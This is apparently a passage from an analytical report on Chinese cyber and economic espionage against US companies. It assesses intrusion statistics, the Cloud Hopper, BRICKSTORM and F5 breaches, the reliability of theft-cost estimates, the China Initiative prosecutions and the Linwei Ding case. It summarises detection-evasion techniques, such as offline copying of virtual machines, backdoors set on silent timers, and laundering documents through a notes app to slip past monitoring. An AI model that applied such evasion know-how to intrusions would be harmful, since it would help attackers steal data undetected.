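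The verdict is the best evidence in these cases that a Chinese intelligence officer sought a company's commercial secrets. The evidence for a wider aviation campaign is weaker. In October 2018 prosecutors in San Diego charged ten people, including two officers of the same Jiangsu bureau, with a series of intrusions between 2010 and 2015. The main target was an airliner engine that a French manufacturer was developing with an American partner. Two Chinese employees at the French company's Suzhou office allegedly helped, one of them by using a USB stick to put malware on a company computer.

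A Chinese state-owned company was developing a comparable engine at the time, so the motive is clear, but it is less clear how much the theft helped. China's C919 airliner entered commercial service in 2023 with engines made by the same French and American partnership. Stolen drawings may have saved Chinese engineers some time, but building an engine also takes special alloys and years of practice in making the parts, which a hacker can't copy from a server.

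### Did the 2015 understanding reduce the theft?

One way to test the understanding that Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015 was to count intrusions before and after it. The security firm FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, did this in *Redline Drawn* (2016). It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or supporting Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it found 262 cases in which these groups had broken into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States.

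FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye's chart shows that the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the understanding. That timing does not fit well with the view of security executives and government advisers, reported in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), who took the decline as a sign that China was keeping its promise. Intrusions fell further just before Xi's visit to Washington, and FireEye thought this drop might have been meant to avoid embarrassment.

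FireEye offered several other causes. Xi was reorganising the PLA, and at the end of 2015 he put its cyber units under a new command. His campaign against corruption also made it riskier for officers to use military hackers for private business, as some probably had. Mandiant's report on Unit 61398 had exposed the army's methods, and the indictment of the five officers came the month before the decline began. In 2015 the United States also threatened sanctions.

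The timing fits the indictment and the reorganisation much better than the understanding. Both were under way in 2014, so the timing can't distinguish between their effects. An American prosecutor would naturally credit the indictment, even though the accused were never likely to appear in court. If officers were moonlighting, Xi had reasons to stop them apart from American pressure.

Some of the apparent fall may also be due to undetected intrusions. FireEye could count only the intrusions it had found, mostly at its own customers. Victims often take months to notice an intrusion, so a report published in June 2016 was bound to miss many that were under way that May. This delay affects the last few points on the chart far more than the decline of late 2014. Hackers may also have become harder to catch. Nick Rossman, a FireEye manager, told Infosecurity that China was probably improving the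 organisation and execution of its operations over several years (Infosecurity Magazine's *China Still Poses Major Cyber Threat Despite Drop in US Attacks*).

The number of intrusions is also weak evidence of whether China broke its promise, which covered only theft meant to help companies. After September 2015, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some of them broke into four firms in the semiconductor business in the spring of 2016, though FireEye saw no data leave. Another group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company. Such software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye said it could not classify thefts of this kind without knowing who used the data.

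Prosecutors provided clearer evidence of commercial theft in 2017 and 2018. In November 2017 they charged three men at Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking Siemens, the credit-analysis firm Moody's Analytics and Trimble, an American maker of satellite-positioning equipment. The alleged theft from Trimble took place in January 2016, four months after the announcement, and involved a product designed to make phones' location data more accurate. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese state, although outside researchers had linked Boyusec to the MSS.

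In December 2018 prosecutors charged two more men, this time alleging that they had worked with the MSS's Tianjin bureau. The U.S. Department of Justice said their intrusions had continued into 2018. Britain and other allies said publicly that the campaign broke China's commitments. By then the United States and China were in a trade war, and Beijing had less reason to protect the relationship.

The understanding may have kept the numbers low for a year or so, but it can't have started the decline, and there is little sign that it had a lasting effect. Much of the hacking seems to have passed from PLA units to the MSS and its contractors, who were better at hiding it. The two men charged in 2018 had found a way to reach many companies without breaking into each one.

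### Cloud Hopper: entering through the IT department

Many companies pay a managed service provider to run their computers. The provider's technicians need administrator accounts on the customers' networks, so anyone who steals a technician's password can enter those networks. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong allegedly belonged to a group called APT10 that began exploiting this access in about 2014. The security industry calls the campaign Cloud Hopper.

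The group sent deceptive emails to the providers' staff, installed malware and collected passwords. It then used the technicians' accounts to log in to customers' machines, compressed the files it wanted and copied them back through the providers' networks before sending them out. To a customer watching its network, this would have looked like its IT provider's normal work. If FireEye's count fell partly because hackers were getting in this way, the number of intrusions could have dropped without a drop in the number of companies losing data.

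According to the indictment, the group took data from providers' customers in at least twelve countries, in industries including banking, telecoms and medical equipment. In an earlier campaign, it allegedly stole hundreds of gigabytes directly from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. Reuters identified Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM among the providers. IBM said it had no evidence that the hackers had taken sensitive data. Reuters also reported that some providers had told customers very little, partly because they feared being held liable.

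Prosecutors charged Zhu and Zhang, like Xu Zewei, with hacking, fraud and identity theft but not with economic espionage. Neither man has appeared in court, and the indictment doesn't identify a Chinese company that received the files.

### Why source code is worth stealing

Sinovel wanted AMSC's source code in order to run it, but spies more often want to read the code they steal. Source code shows how a program checks a password or handles an unexpected message, and a reader may find a mistake that lets an outsider in. Programmers sometimes leave passwords in the code as well. One such mistake in a firewall or an email system can open the networks of thousands of customers. An intruder who can change the code could go further and hide a way in, which the company would then send to customers in an update.

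Stolen source code makes flaws easier to find and gives the thief a head start over everyone who doesn't have it, but it isn't essential. Researchers often find flaws in compiled programs, and anyone can read the source code of Linux, which runs much of the internet.

Google may have suffered a theft of this kind in December 2009, in a campaign that the security firm McAfee named Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that intruders had stolen intellectual property from the company and attacked at least twenty other large companies, but it did not identify the property. The New York Times later reported that the stolen property included source code for the system that checked users' passwords across Google's services. Such code could help an attacker look for ways around the password check, though nobody has shown that the thieves found one.

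Google thought a main aim of the attack was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was opened. The choice of targets points towards the Chinese government, but Google said only that the attack came from China. The next day, *Google's New Approach* (Villeneuve, 2010) called the government's role unclear. American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published later that year quoted a Chinese contact who blamed the country's leadership, but this is hearsay. In 2013 the Washington Post reported that the intruders had also reached Google's records of surveillance orders, much as Salt Typhoon later did at the telephone companies.

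### BRICKSTORM

In the BRICKSTORM intrusions, hackers stole both source code and suppliers' access to their customers' systems. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets intruders return to a machine and control it. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group that Google calls UNC5221 used it against American law firms, technology companies, online software providers and firms that handle other companies' back-office work. All of these hold other people's secrets or have access to their systems.

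The group installs the backdoor on equipment that can't run monitoring software, then moves to vCenter, a program for managing virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and many companies run most of their servers this way. From vCenter, the intruders can copy the server that holds everyone's passwords. They read the files from the copy's disk without switching it on, so the security software inside it never starts. In a log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruders made such a copy and deleted it within half an hour.

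They used these passwords to log in to companies' internal code repositories through the normal web page and downloaded whole collections of source code as ZIP files. They also read the email of developers and system administrators and, in other cases, people whose work related to China's economic or intelligence interests. After one victim called in investigators, the group installed a new copy of the backdoor with a timer that kept it silent for months.

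*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by CISA, the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, assesses that the users of the BRICKSTORM malware are Chinese state-sponsored. The intruders were in one organisation's network from April 2024 until at least September 2025. They found an outside service provider's password and used it to reach vCenter. They also copied the keys from a server that confirms employees' identities to other services. Such keys may allow intruders to forge logins, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's key, but the agencies do not say that this happened here.

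The agencies published little of the reasoning behind their attribution. One clue in Google's report is that the group mostly copied virtual machines between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Beijing time. This is weak evidence by itself, for the reasons that apply to all evidence based on working hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Volexity later found the malware on another victim's file-storage system. The intruders had been getting in through that victim's own remote-access service. They had used a flaw that the manufacturer didn't fix until March 2026.

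Google suspects that the group studies stolen code to develop zero-days, which it could then use in later thefts. Google has seen the group use a zero-day but has not publicly linked any zero-day to code the group stole.

### F5's unfixed flaws

F5, a Seattle company, makes BIG-IP, a range of devices and software that many large companies and government agencies use to distribute incoming website traffic among their servers. On 9 August 2025, F5 learned that intruders had been in its systems for a long time. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the intruders had taken part of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. F5's engineers had already found and described these flaws, so the intruders did not have to search the source code for them.

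F5 announced the theft in mid-October, after the Justice Department had asked it to wait, and released fixes at the same time. The delay left customers unaware for two months that someone might have instructions for attacking them. An earlier announcement would have warned them, but it would also have alerted other hackers that there were flaws to look for. NCSC's *Confirmed compromise of F5 network*, a notice from Britain's cyber-security agency, warned that the stolen material could help attackers write exploits, take passwords stored on the devices and move further into customers' networks.

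According to F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident*, the company found no sign that the intruders had altered the software before F5 sent it out, which would have been the worst outcome, and two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, agreed. When it announced the incident, F5 also said it knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws.

The evidence of China's involvement is weaker for the F5 breach than for BRICKSTORM in general. F5 blamed a nation state but did not name it. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the hackers worked for China (Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025)). F5 also sent its customers a guide to finding BRICKSTORM on their networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which suggests that F5 had found the malware on its own network. Stealing a technology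 supplier's code fits what Google had reported about UNC5221 three weeks earlier, though any capable intelligence service would have wanted F5's list of unfixed flaws.

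## How large is the theft, and how good are the estimates?

A judge put AMSC's loss from the Sinovel theft at more than $550 million. Courts have valued very few other thefts linked to China, and most victims publish no figure. Anyone estimating a national total therefore has to multiply other figures instead of adding up known losses, and the result depends mostly on which figures they choose.

### Where the $225–600 billion comes from

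The best-known figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China. The IP Commission (2017) estimated that theft of intellectual property cost the American economy more than $225 billion a year, and possibly as much as $600 billion. It added up three kinds of loss:

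| Kind of loss | What the Commission multiplied | Low ($ billion) | High ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | 20% of $143–203 billion of fakes | 29 | 41 |
| Pirated software | 0.1% of American GDP | 18 | 18 |
| Stolen trade secrets | 1–3% of American GDP | 180 | 540 |
| Total | | 227 | 599 |

The counterfeit figure is at least based on a count of goods that customs seized. The Commission assumed that one in five fakes replaced a genuine sale, but admitted that nobody can know the real proportion. It left out patent infringement because it found no reliable figures.

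Trade secrets make up four-fifths of the low total and nine-tenths of the high one, so the estimate depends mostly on the range of 1 to 3 per cent. The Commission took that range from a 2014 study by the consultancy PwC and CREATe, a non-profit that helps companies protect their secrets. CREATe's chief executive presented the study to a Senate subcommittee (Passman, 2014, *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft*).

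The researchers did not count stolen secrets, but looked up eight other quantities as a share of GDP and reasoned that trade secret theft was probably of a similar size. One was American research spending (2.7 per cent). The other seven were illicit activities: workplace fraud (5), illicit money leaving developing countries (3.7), American tax evasion (3.25), corruption (2.9), black markets (2.5), drug trafficking (1.4) and software piracy (0.1). The researchers wrote that most of the eight lay between 1 and 3 per cent, but only four do, including research spending.

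Passman told the senators that the problem was massive "whatever the exact number". CREATe had just launched a service to help companies improve their protection, and PwC sells similar advice, so neither had much reason to look for a smaller number. The study also quoted the Commission's 2013 view that the exact value of stolen intellectual property was "unknowable", yet in 2017 the Commission used the study to calculate that value.

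*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (Ciuriak and Ptashkina, 2021), a paper by two economists for a Canadian think tank, rejects the method. Its first objection is that if research spending measures the value of new secrets, a loss of 3 per cent of GDP would mean that thieves take more secrets each year than companies create. CREATe could answer that research is worth more than it costs, and that many secrets, such as customer lists, don't come from research. The second objection is harder to answer. American courts award about $100 million a year for trade secret theft. If the true loss were $180 billion, companies would be recovering less than a tenth of one per cent of it, even though they spend heavily on protecting their secrets and have strong reasons to sue.

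Ciuriak and Ptashkina proposed shoplifting as a better comparison. American retailers lose about 1.62 per cent of their stock to theft of all kinds. Applying that rate to the roughly $129 billion a year that foreigners pay American companies to use their intellectual property gives about $2 billion. This is still not an especially good proxy, because a company whose files are copied still has them and can't count its losses as a shop counts missing stock. AMSC's loss alone would be more than a quarter of the $2 billion annual estimate.

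The $2 billion estimate looks too low, and the $180 billion estimate has almost no evidence behind it. The lower one leaves out thefts within the United States, but even allowing for that, a ninetyfold gap shows how little is known about the scale of the theft.

A theft can also benefit the thief more than it hurts the victim. If a Chinese company copies a design but never competes with its owner, the owner may lose very little. Ciuriak and Ptashkina cite research which found that industrial espionage added about 0.3 per cent a year to East German incomes. It probably cost West Germany little, because the two states traded so little with each other. Unlike any of the larger estimates, that research measured an effect of real spying, but it measured the thief's gain rather than the victim's loss.

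### How little of it concerns China or hacking

The Commission's total covers theft by anyone, using any method, including an American salesman who takes a customer list to an American rival. The Commission called China the world's principal infringer but did not estimate its share of the total, or the share stolen by hacking. It reported that the mainland and Hong Kong accounted for 87 per cent of the counterfeit goods seized at the American border. Even if the same share applied to all the counterfeit goods in the estimate, they would account for $25–36 billion of the total, and copying goods such as handbags does not require hacking.

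The Commission also quoted William Evanina, an American counter-intelligence official, who said in 2015 that economic espionage through hacking cost $400 billion a year. The Commission gave no method for his figure, but noted that it had found no evidence against it and that the figure fell within the range of its own estimate.

Later users dropped the qualifications. In August 2017 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, wrote that theft of intellectual property cost American businesses as much as $600 billion a year and that China accounted for 87 per cent of seized counterfeits (American Institute in Taiwan, *American Genius is under Attack from China*, 2017). Both numbers are in the Commission's report, but a reader who sees them together is likely to assume that China takes most of the $600 billion. The IP Commission (2018) itself then presented its upper limit as the probable figure, telling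 trade officials that the annual loss "likely reaches $600 billion" and comparing it with the trade deficit with China.

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The U.S. Needs a More Accurate Estimate of China's Commercial Espionage* gives a much higher figure of $5.6 trillion a year, or a fifth of American GDP. It estimates from Soviet records that spies carry out about 25 undetected operations for each one the victim knows about, and multiplies the $225 billion by 25 to account for undetected theft. This is a mistake, because the $225 billion was not a total of losses that companies had detected and reported, as the article assumes.

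### The White House economists' range

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) uses a better method and gives a smaller estimate, $57–109 billion in 2016. That figure includes thefts and attacks that take websites offline, by all attackers, including criminals and disgruntled employees.

The economists searched Reuters headlines for attacks on particular companies and measured what happened to each company's share price over the next seven days. Between 2014 and January 2017, victims lost an average of 1.01 per cent of their market value. A survey suggested that an organisation had a 13.85 per cent chance of a serious data breach in any year. All publicly traded American companies together were worth $26.6 trillion, so:

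13.85% × 1.01% × $26.6 trillion = $37.2 billion

Adding knock-on losses at connected companies, and losses to private firms, government and individuals, brought the total to $57 billion.

Share prices are a sensible measure of the damage because investors lose money if they misjudge it. But the economists applied the average fall after publicised attacks to all serious breaches, and attacks that make the headlines are probably worse than ordinary ones. Investors also can't react to thefts that nobody has discovered, and many spies want theirs to stay secret. Victims of intellectual property theft had the largest falls, at 6.3 per cent on average, but there were only five such cases. The economists put the government's loss at just $0.4 billion because they used a percentage from the stock market, which can't measure the harm from losing files on millions of people with security clearances.

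For the higher figure, the economists tried to allow for attacks that companies did not disclose. They noted that the hackers who broke into Google in the Aurora campaign also broke into 34 other large companies, only one of which disclosed it. Reuters had reported 34 new attacks on American companies in 2016, so the economists multiplied that number by 34 to get 1,156 attacks, or about 27 per cent of all listed companies. Using this share instead of 13.85 per cent raised the total to $109 billion.

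If two of those 34 companies had made an announcement instead of one, the same calculation would give about $55 billion, below the lower estimate. The upper end of the White House range therefore depends on one company's decision to go public. The Council of Economic Advisers acknowledged in a footnote that it would have liked more examples.

It did not estimate China's share either, but it cited Verizon figures in which state-linked groups made up 18 per cent of attackers. If their attacks cost as much as everyone else's, all foreign governments would account for roughly $10–20 billion, of which China's share is unknown. This is a rough indication at best, because espionage may well do more damage per attack than ordinary crime.

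### How one answer can dominate a survey

Researchers often estimate the cost of cybercrime by asking a sample of people what they lost and scaling up the answers. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by two Microsoft researchers (Florêncio and Herley, 2016), shows that this method can produce badly wrong estimates.

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people about their losses and wants a total for a population of 200 million. Each person in the sample stands for 200,000 others. If 999 people lost nothing and one reports losing $50,000, the estimate is:

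$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

That person may have misremembered, exaggerated or typed an extra zero. A larger sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) reproduces an example from the same researchers in which 5,000 people are surveyed and each answer counts 40,000 times, so a single false claim of $25,000 adds $1 billion to the estimate. The mistakes don't cancel out, because people can overstate a loss without limit but can't report a loss below zero.

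This nearly happened in a 2006 Federal Trade Commission survey of identity theft, which had about 5,000 respondents. Staff threw out two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it contradicted the person's own record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. Florêncio and Herley found that most cybercrime surveys published too little for outsiders to check the answers this way. A survey is more useful if it gives the median loss as well as the mean, since a mean many times the median shows that a few large answers produce most of the total.

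Survey estimates also depend on who replies. If half of the victims answer but only a tenth of everyone else does, the ratio of victims to non-victims will be five times as high in the sample as in the population.

Large answers can be true, because losses are very uneven. A survey of a thousand companies would probably miss the next case like AMSC's and give too low a total. The White House economists had the same difficulty, although they did not survey victims. The average loss among their companies was $498 million per attack, but the median was $15 million. When they removed the most extreme 1 per cent at each end, the average fell to $338 million. Losses from trade secret theft are likely to be at least as uneven, so even an honest and careful survey could give very different totals from one year to the next.

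### Has China taken most American adults' data?

In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that an American adult was more likely than not to have had personal data stolen by China. This claim can be tested against the published totals for the main breaches, which are about 147 million people for Equifax, 79 million for Anthem and 22 million for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The United States had about 252 million adults at the time of the Equifax breach. It is unknown how many people had data stolen in more than one of these breaches.

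| Overlap between the three breaches | Adults affected | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: everyone in the smaller two is also in Equifax's | 147 million | 58% |
| Random: being in one makes no difference to being in another | 186 million | 74% |
| None | 248 million | 98% |

The middle row assumes that the three breaches were independent. About 42 per cent of adults escaped the Equifax breach, 69 per cent escaped Anthem and 91 per cent escaped OPM, so the share who escaped all three would be 0.42 × 0.69 × 0.91, or about 26 per cent. That would leave about 74 per cent affected by at least one.

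They were probably not quite independent. Someone with a steady job is more likely to have both a credit file and health insurance, so the overlap should be larger than chance would produce, and the true share should be somewhat below 74 per cent.

The table also wrongly assumes that every record belongs to a different living adult in the United States. Anthem insured whole families, so some of its records are children's. If a quarter of them were, the middle figure would fall to about 71 per cent. Some people in the Equifax and OPM files had died or moved abroad. The lowest figure depends only on Equifax, which kept files on people who borrow money and so had few records of children. For that figure to fall below half, more than 20 million of Equifax's 147 million records would have to be duplicates or belong to children, dead people or emigrants.

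The figures support Wray's claim if China was behind the Equifax breach, which alone covers a majority of adults. The Anthem and OPM breaches together cover at most 101 million people, or 40 per cent of adults, and the public evidence against the Chinese state is weaker for both. The claim therefore rests on one detailed indictment of four PLA members, which no court has tested. It also concerns only what hackers copied, not whether anyone in Beijing has looked at the data.

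### What the counts count

Wray also said in 2020 that the FBI was opening a new China-related counter-intelligence case about every ten hours, and that such cases made up almost half of the nearly 5,000 under way. That rate is about 880 cases a year. These are investigations, not proven thefts, and they include attempts to recruit officials and harass dissidents as well as hacking. The FBI also opens more of them when it assigns more agents to China-related work. By early 2022 Wray put the rate at one every twelve hours, about a sixth lower, but hardly anyone took the fall as evidence that China was spying less.

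In January 2024 Wray told Congress that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least fifty to one even if all those staff worked only on China, as Lin recalls in his testimony. Wray had used the same ratio the previous year at a hearing on the FBI's budget. The comparison leaves out the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, which do much of America's work against foreign hackers. The FBI has not explained how it counted the hackers, and since many work for contractors such as i-Soon, the total depends on whose staff it included.

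The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to early 2023, or about ten a year. Outsiders can check each one. The list leaves out cases of smuggling controlled goods and more than 1,200 lawsuits that American companies have brought against Chinese ones over intellectual property, so the total is a useful minimum. But it is a poor guide to trends, because newspapers report more cases when the subject is already in the news. It also doesn't show how much was stolen, since the theft of 147 million people's records counts as one case, the same as an engineer taking files on a USB stick.

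Percentage increases are even less informative. Smith (2025), in *Chinese Cyber Espionage Surges 150%, House Committee Warns*, cites a House Homeland Security Committee document reporting that attacks linked to China rose 150 per cent in 2024, and 300 per cent in some industries. Smith gives no starting number, so the 150 per cent rise could be from 10 attacks to 25 or from 1,000 to 2,500. The figure matches one the security firm CrowdStrike published in February 2025 about activity it had observed. Such a count can grow because hackers are more active, but also because the firm has more customers, better detection or more confidence in attributing attacks to China. The committee's chairman used the document to argue for ending a government shutdown and restoring a lapsed law on sharing information about cyber threats.

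Between April 2025 and March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to groups linked to China. This is a share of the intrusions that CrowdStrike detected and attributed to a government, so it excludes intrusions by criminals. Criminals were behind 65 per cent of what the firm calls hands-on-keyboard operations against technology companies, in which a person types commands inside the network. A single North Korean group accounted for 47 per cent of the state-sponsored operations of that type, mostly by getting its members hired as remote workers under false names.

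These last two figures imply that Chinese groups carried out at most about 19 per cent of the hands-on work, because governments were behind no more than 35 per cent of it and groups other than the North Korean one carried out 53 per cent of the government share. That limit and "more than 58 per cent" can both be true of the same companies in the same year. The 58 per cent figure is more relevant to a company worried about spies, and the 19 per cent figure to one deciding how to divide its whole security budget.

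CrowdStrike sells protection against these groups and ends its announcement by offering a free trial. It has an interest in alarming its customers, but no obvious interest in blaming China rather than Russia. Outsiders also can't repeat the count, which is a larger problem. CrowdStrike did not identify the companies attacked, and China's embassy in Washington dismissed the findings, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). The firm also thinks AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China, but this is a judgement about motives and not part of the count.

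Firms with different customers get very different figures for China's share. The Council of Economic Advisers quotes Verizon's 2013 finding that China accounted for 96 per cent of the economic espionage cases in its data. The two figures support the claim that China is usually the largest source of state espionage that American security firms find, but they don't show that its share has fallen from 96 to 58 per cent.

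### The China Initiative

Prosecutions should be better evidence than any of these counts, because a court examines each one. In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department effort to bring more of them. The department told prosecutors nationwide to prioritize trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that benefited China, and to look for people in universities whom China was using to obtain technology.

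The department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so its results are hard to count. *MIT Technology Review* made the most thorough attempt in December 2021, identifying 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had not told a university or funding agency about a Chinese post or grant. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then.

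Some of the convictions were for the kind of theft the department had described. The initiative's cases included those against Yanjun Xu, the MSS officer who sought GE's fan-blade designs, and Xiaorong You, a chemist who took Coca-Cola's and another employer's formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans to set up a company in China. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in April 2021.

The cases against academics went much worse for prosecutors. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first to go to trial, in June 2021. An FBI agent admitted at the trial to using false information in the investigation. The jury could not agree, and the judge later acquitted Hu. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting researchers accused of hiding ties to the Chinese military. In January 2022 they dropped the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts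 Institute of Technology, after learning that the funding agency had not required him to disclose the posts at issue. A jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese funding and failing to report income, but prosecutors never accused him of stealing anything.

Critics, including many scientists and civil rights groups, argued that the department had started with people who had ties to China and then looked for crimes. They pointed out that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The collapsed cases support this criticism, because several of those defendants lost their jobs or spent a year or more under charges that prosecutors could not sustain.

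Defenders replied that the totals are misleading. Hackers and intelligence officers living in China were never likely to be convicted, so charging them lowers the conviction rate however strong the evidence is. Charging them also raises the share of defendants with Chinese heritage above what it would be among people arrested in the United States. Both points are fair, but neither explains the failed prosecutions of professors, who were in the country and came to court.

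Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found genuine security concerns behind the cases, but that grouping them under one label had created a harmful perception of bias and discouraged scientists from working in the United States.

Despite a national mandate and strong political support, prosecutors in the China Initiative won only a handful of convictions for economic espionage in three years, fewer than the largest estimates of theft would suggest. But prosecutors see only the thefts that companies discover and report, and intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to keep watching a spy rather than reveal in court how they found one. The legal test is also demanding. In one of the initiative's first cases, prosecutors accused the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company,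 of stealing memory-chip designs from the American firm Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. In 2024 a judge acquitted Jinhua, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case.

The US Justice Department has said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions allege a benefit to the Chinese state, and that about 60 per cent of its trade secret cases have some link to China. These are shares of the cases prosecutors chose to bring, in years when they had orders to look for Chinese involvement. They kept bringing such cases after the China Initiative ended, and in March 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer.

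## Have AI companies' secrets or models been stolen for China?

Ding's case is the best-documented theft of AI secrets with a link to China. In August 2026 the trial judge upheld his convictions for trade secret theft but overturned those for economic espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, not a model. For most other incidents at AI companies there is no evidence of a Chinese role, and for the rest the evidence is much weaker than in Ding's case.

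### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, where thousands of chips work together to train a model or answer users' questions. Google designs some of these chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and buys others, called graphics processing units (GPUs). Ding's job gave him permission to read internal documents about both kinds of chip.

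The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates the first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last of the series to 2 May 2023. Ding copied material from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He uploaded 129 files on the first day, according to The Wire China.

Copying through the Notes app made the uploads harder to spot. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the record of a document's author and original folder, which Google's monitoring software uses to recognise sensitive documents. The software also records about six million uploads and downloads a day, so a PDF without those details was easy to miss.

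News reports give different figures for how much Ding took, mainly because they count different things. He uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of those documents, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets, and the usual figure of "more than two thousand pages" refers to these.

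The secrets covered the design of Google's TPUs, the machines that hold them, and the software that divides a job among thousands of chips. They also covered a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines. The documents could help someone build and run a computer for training AI models. The documents did not include the weights of Gemini, Google's model.

Prosecutors said the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Nobody has tested either claim, because Ding's company never built the computer.

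### Two start-ups in China

Ding had been in touch with a Chinese recruiter since 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies without success. One thought he had too little experience with GPUs, and another worried that engineers used to Google's in-house systems would struggle elsewhere. In May 2022 he spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a data-privacy start-up. The uploads began the same month. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800).

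In August, Yuan came close to asking for Google's secrets. He sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Moma, Google's internal website, and asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. He said the documents were confidential, but a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. Engineers can take their general skills to a new employer, but Ding still worked for Google and had already uploaded nearly 600 documents.

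Ding spent the following winter in China, where he and Yuan planned to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They met several well-known investment firms. One asked for more technical detail, but none invested. Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023.

Ding then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to sell software for running large groups of AI chips. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a private investment firm in Beijing that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors alleged that he deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. They said the product in his demonstration video was Google's, and that he listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference, with an email address that Ding controlled. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the vice-president, Ding downloaded a program to disguise his voice. It is unclear whether the call took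 place.

MiraclePlus accepted Ding, and that November an affiliate agreed to invest in return for 7 per cent of Zhisuan. Four days later he told investors in Beijing that his company would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

### How Google found out

In early December 2023 Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he was not planning to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case.

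Ding was in China during the call. At his request, an intern had been scanning his badge at the entrance to his California office so that he seemed to be at work. Google had an alarm meant to catch this by comparing where an employee's badge was scanned with where their computer connected to the network, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch.

That month Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. Then someone outside Google told the company about his presentation. Its staff searched his records, found that he had uploaded files for a year and locked his laptop. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

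Google therefore caught Ding mainly because he publicized what he was doing. An engineer who quietly took the same files to a job at a Chinese company might not have been caught, which is a reason to think careless thieves are over-represented among the known cases.

### The verdict and the ruling on intent

On 29 January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, a jury in San Francisco took about three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts. Prosecutors had sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged him with theft and economic espionage for each. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI.

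Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents were not really secret, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and Google labelled its confidential files inconsistently. They also pointed out that Ding had never used, sold or shared the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone. But copying a trade secret can be a crime even if the thief never uses it. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He left the espionage counts for a later decision.

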